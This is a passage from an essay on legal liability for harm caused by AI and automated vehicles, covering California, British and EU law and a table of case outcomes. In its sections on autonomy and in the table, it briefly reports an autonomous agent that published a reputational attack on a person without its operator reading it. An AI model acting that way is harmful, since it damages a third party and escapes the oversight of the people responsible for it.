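Air Canada's argument would now fail in California. AB 316, a state law in force since January 2026, bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the alleged harm autonomously.

AB 316 stops companies from inventing responsibility gaps, but it does not close the real ones. Defendants can still argue that they did not cause the harm, that they could not have foreseen it, or that someone else was at fault. A developer whose agent did something truly unpredictable therefore could not argue that "the AI did it" but could still use Matthias's argument about foresight.

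California has also had to decide what the police should do when a driverless car breaks a traffic rule. In September 2025, officers in San Bruno stopped a Waymo after an illegal U-turn but could not write a ticket because there was no driver to give it to. Since July 2026, the police have been able to send the company a notice of noncompliance, which the company must report to the state's motor vehicle department. The notice carries no fine of its own, but the department can use such reports when it decides whether to restrict a company's permit. For a company with thousands of cars, a threat to its permit is probably a better incentive than a ticket.

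Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 tries to prevent moral crumple zones. Once the government has authorised a car to drive itself, the person in the driver's seat will be immune from prosecution for how it drives while the self-driving feature is on. A company will have to answer to the regulator for how each authorised vehicle drives. Hiding safety information from the regulator or giving it false information is a crime, with heavier penalties if the concealed problem leads to a death. The government plans to bring the full scheme into force in the second half of 2027.

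The Act would not have helped Vasquez, because its immunity covers users of authorised cars and she was testing one still in development. Even in an authorised car, the user has to take over when the vehicle signals for it with enough warning, and can be prosecuted for what happens after that. The division of responsibility between user and company is much clearer than it was in Arizona, but there will still be crashes in which a car handed back control too late.

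Under a British Act of 2018, when an automated car causes a crash while driving itself, the insurer pays the victim and can then try to recover the money from whoever was at fault. The victim does not have to wait for fault to be settled or prove that the software was defective.

The European Union has concentrated on the problem of proof. Its new Product Liability Directive covers products that go on sale after 9 December 2026, and it treats software, including AI, as a product. An injured person can claim without showing that the maker was careless, but has to show that the product was defective and caused the damage. Three of its rules deal with difficulties like those in the Tesla litigation and in Matthias's argument:

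- A court can order a company to disclose relevant evidence, and if the company does not, the court will presume that the product was defective.
- A court can also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claim is likely to be right.
- In judging whether a product is defective, the court considers how it might change by learning after the sale. A maker that keeps control of the software cannot escape merely because the defect appeared later.

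The maker does not have to pay, however, if scientific and technical knowledge at the time could not have revealed the defect, although member states may remove this defence for some products. The defence is narrow, because it depends on what anyone could have known and not on what one company knew. But it excuses the maker in the cases that most resemble a real responsibility gap, so a pessimist can fairly say that the directive is weakest in the cases that best support premise 2.

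The directive also covers only certain kinds of loss, such as injury, property damage and lost data. It would not cover Moffatt's overpriced ticket or the damage to Shambaugh's reputation. It excludes free software that nobody supplies commercially. A second proposal, the AI Liability Directive, would have helped claimants get evidence and prove causation when harm was somebody's fault, for example when biased software rejected a job applicant. The European Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and it did so later that year. Fault-based claims now depend on each member state's law.

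### Autonomy, secrecy and the cases nobody sees

Machine autonomy caused some of the harm in these cases. Vasquez grew complacent and looked away while the car drove itself, and an agent published an attack that its operator had never read. But autonomy seldom explains why people escaped responsibility. Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber, and nobody has explained why. Tesla's records took years to surface, the Pentagon kept its inquiry secret, and the agent's operator was anonymous. A ban on autonomous systems would not reduce prosecutors' discretion or military secrecy. Laws that force disclosure address these causes directly, at least where governments are willing to apply them to themselves.

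The absence of true responsibility gaps from court records is weak evidence that they do not exist, because such a gap would tend to leave no verdict. Lawyers who are paid only if they win will not take a case in which everybody seems to have been careful, and prosecutors do not charge people they think are blameless. Settlements also distort the record, because companies have most reason to settle when the evidence against them is strong. Small losses rarely reach a court, and Moffatt was unusual in pursuing his.

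Crash reports would be a better sample. Since 2021, American regulators have required companies to report crashes involving automated driving, whether or not anyone was at fault. Researchers could draw cases from these reports at random and ask independent investigators whether an attentive human driver would have avoided each crash, and whether anyone who built or operated the car had been careless. The strongest candidates for gaps would be crashes that an attentive driver would have avoided but where nobody had been careless. Their share of the sample would be a first estimate of how common gaps are on the road.

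The table's entries on payment and criminal guilt come from the record as of December 2026. The last column is a judgement based on the published evidence, since it isn't a court's job to decide who deserves moral blame.

| Case | Payment | Criminal guilt | Moral blame |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uber crash, Tempe | Uber settled with the family | Vasquez, for endangerment; prosecutors did not charge Uber | Vasquez, and the people at Uber who designed the tests |
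| Tesla crash, Key Largo | McGee settled; Tesla owes $243 million unless its appeal succeeds | No finding against Tesla | McGee for not looking, and Tesla for tolerating known misuse |
| Air Canada's chatbot | Air Canada, about C$812 | Not at issue | Air Canada, mildly, for not checking its chatbot |
| Suits against OpenAI | Undecided | Not at issue in these suits | Disputed |
| Chail and Replika | Not at issue | Chail | Chail; the court did not settle the company's share |
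| School strike, Minab | None known | No known charges | Probably those who left old data in use and ignored warnings, but their names are secret |
| Agent that attacked Shambaugh | None known | No known charges | The anonymous operator |
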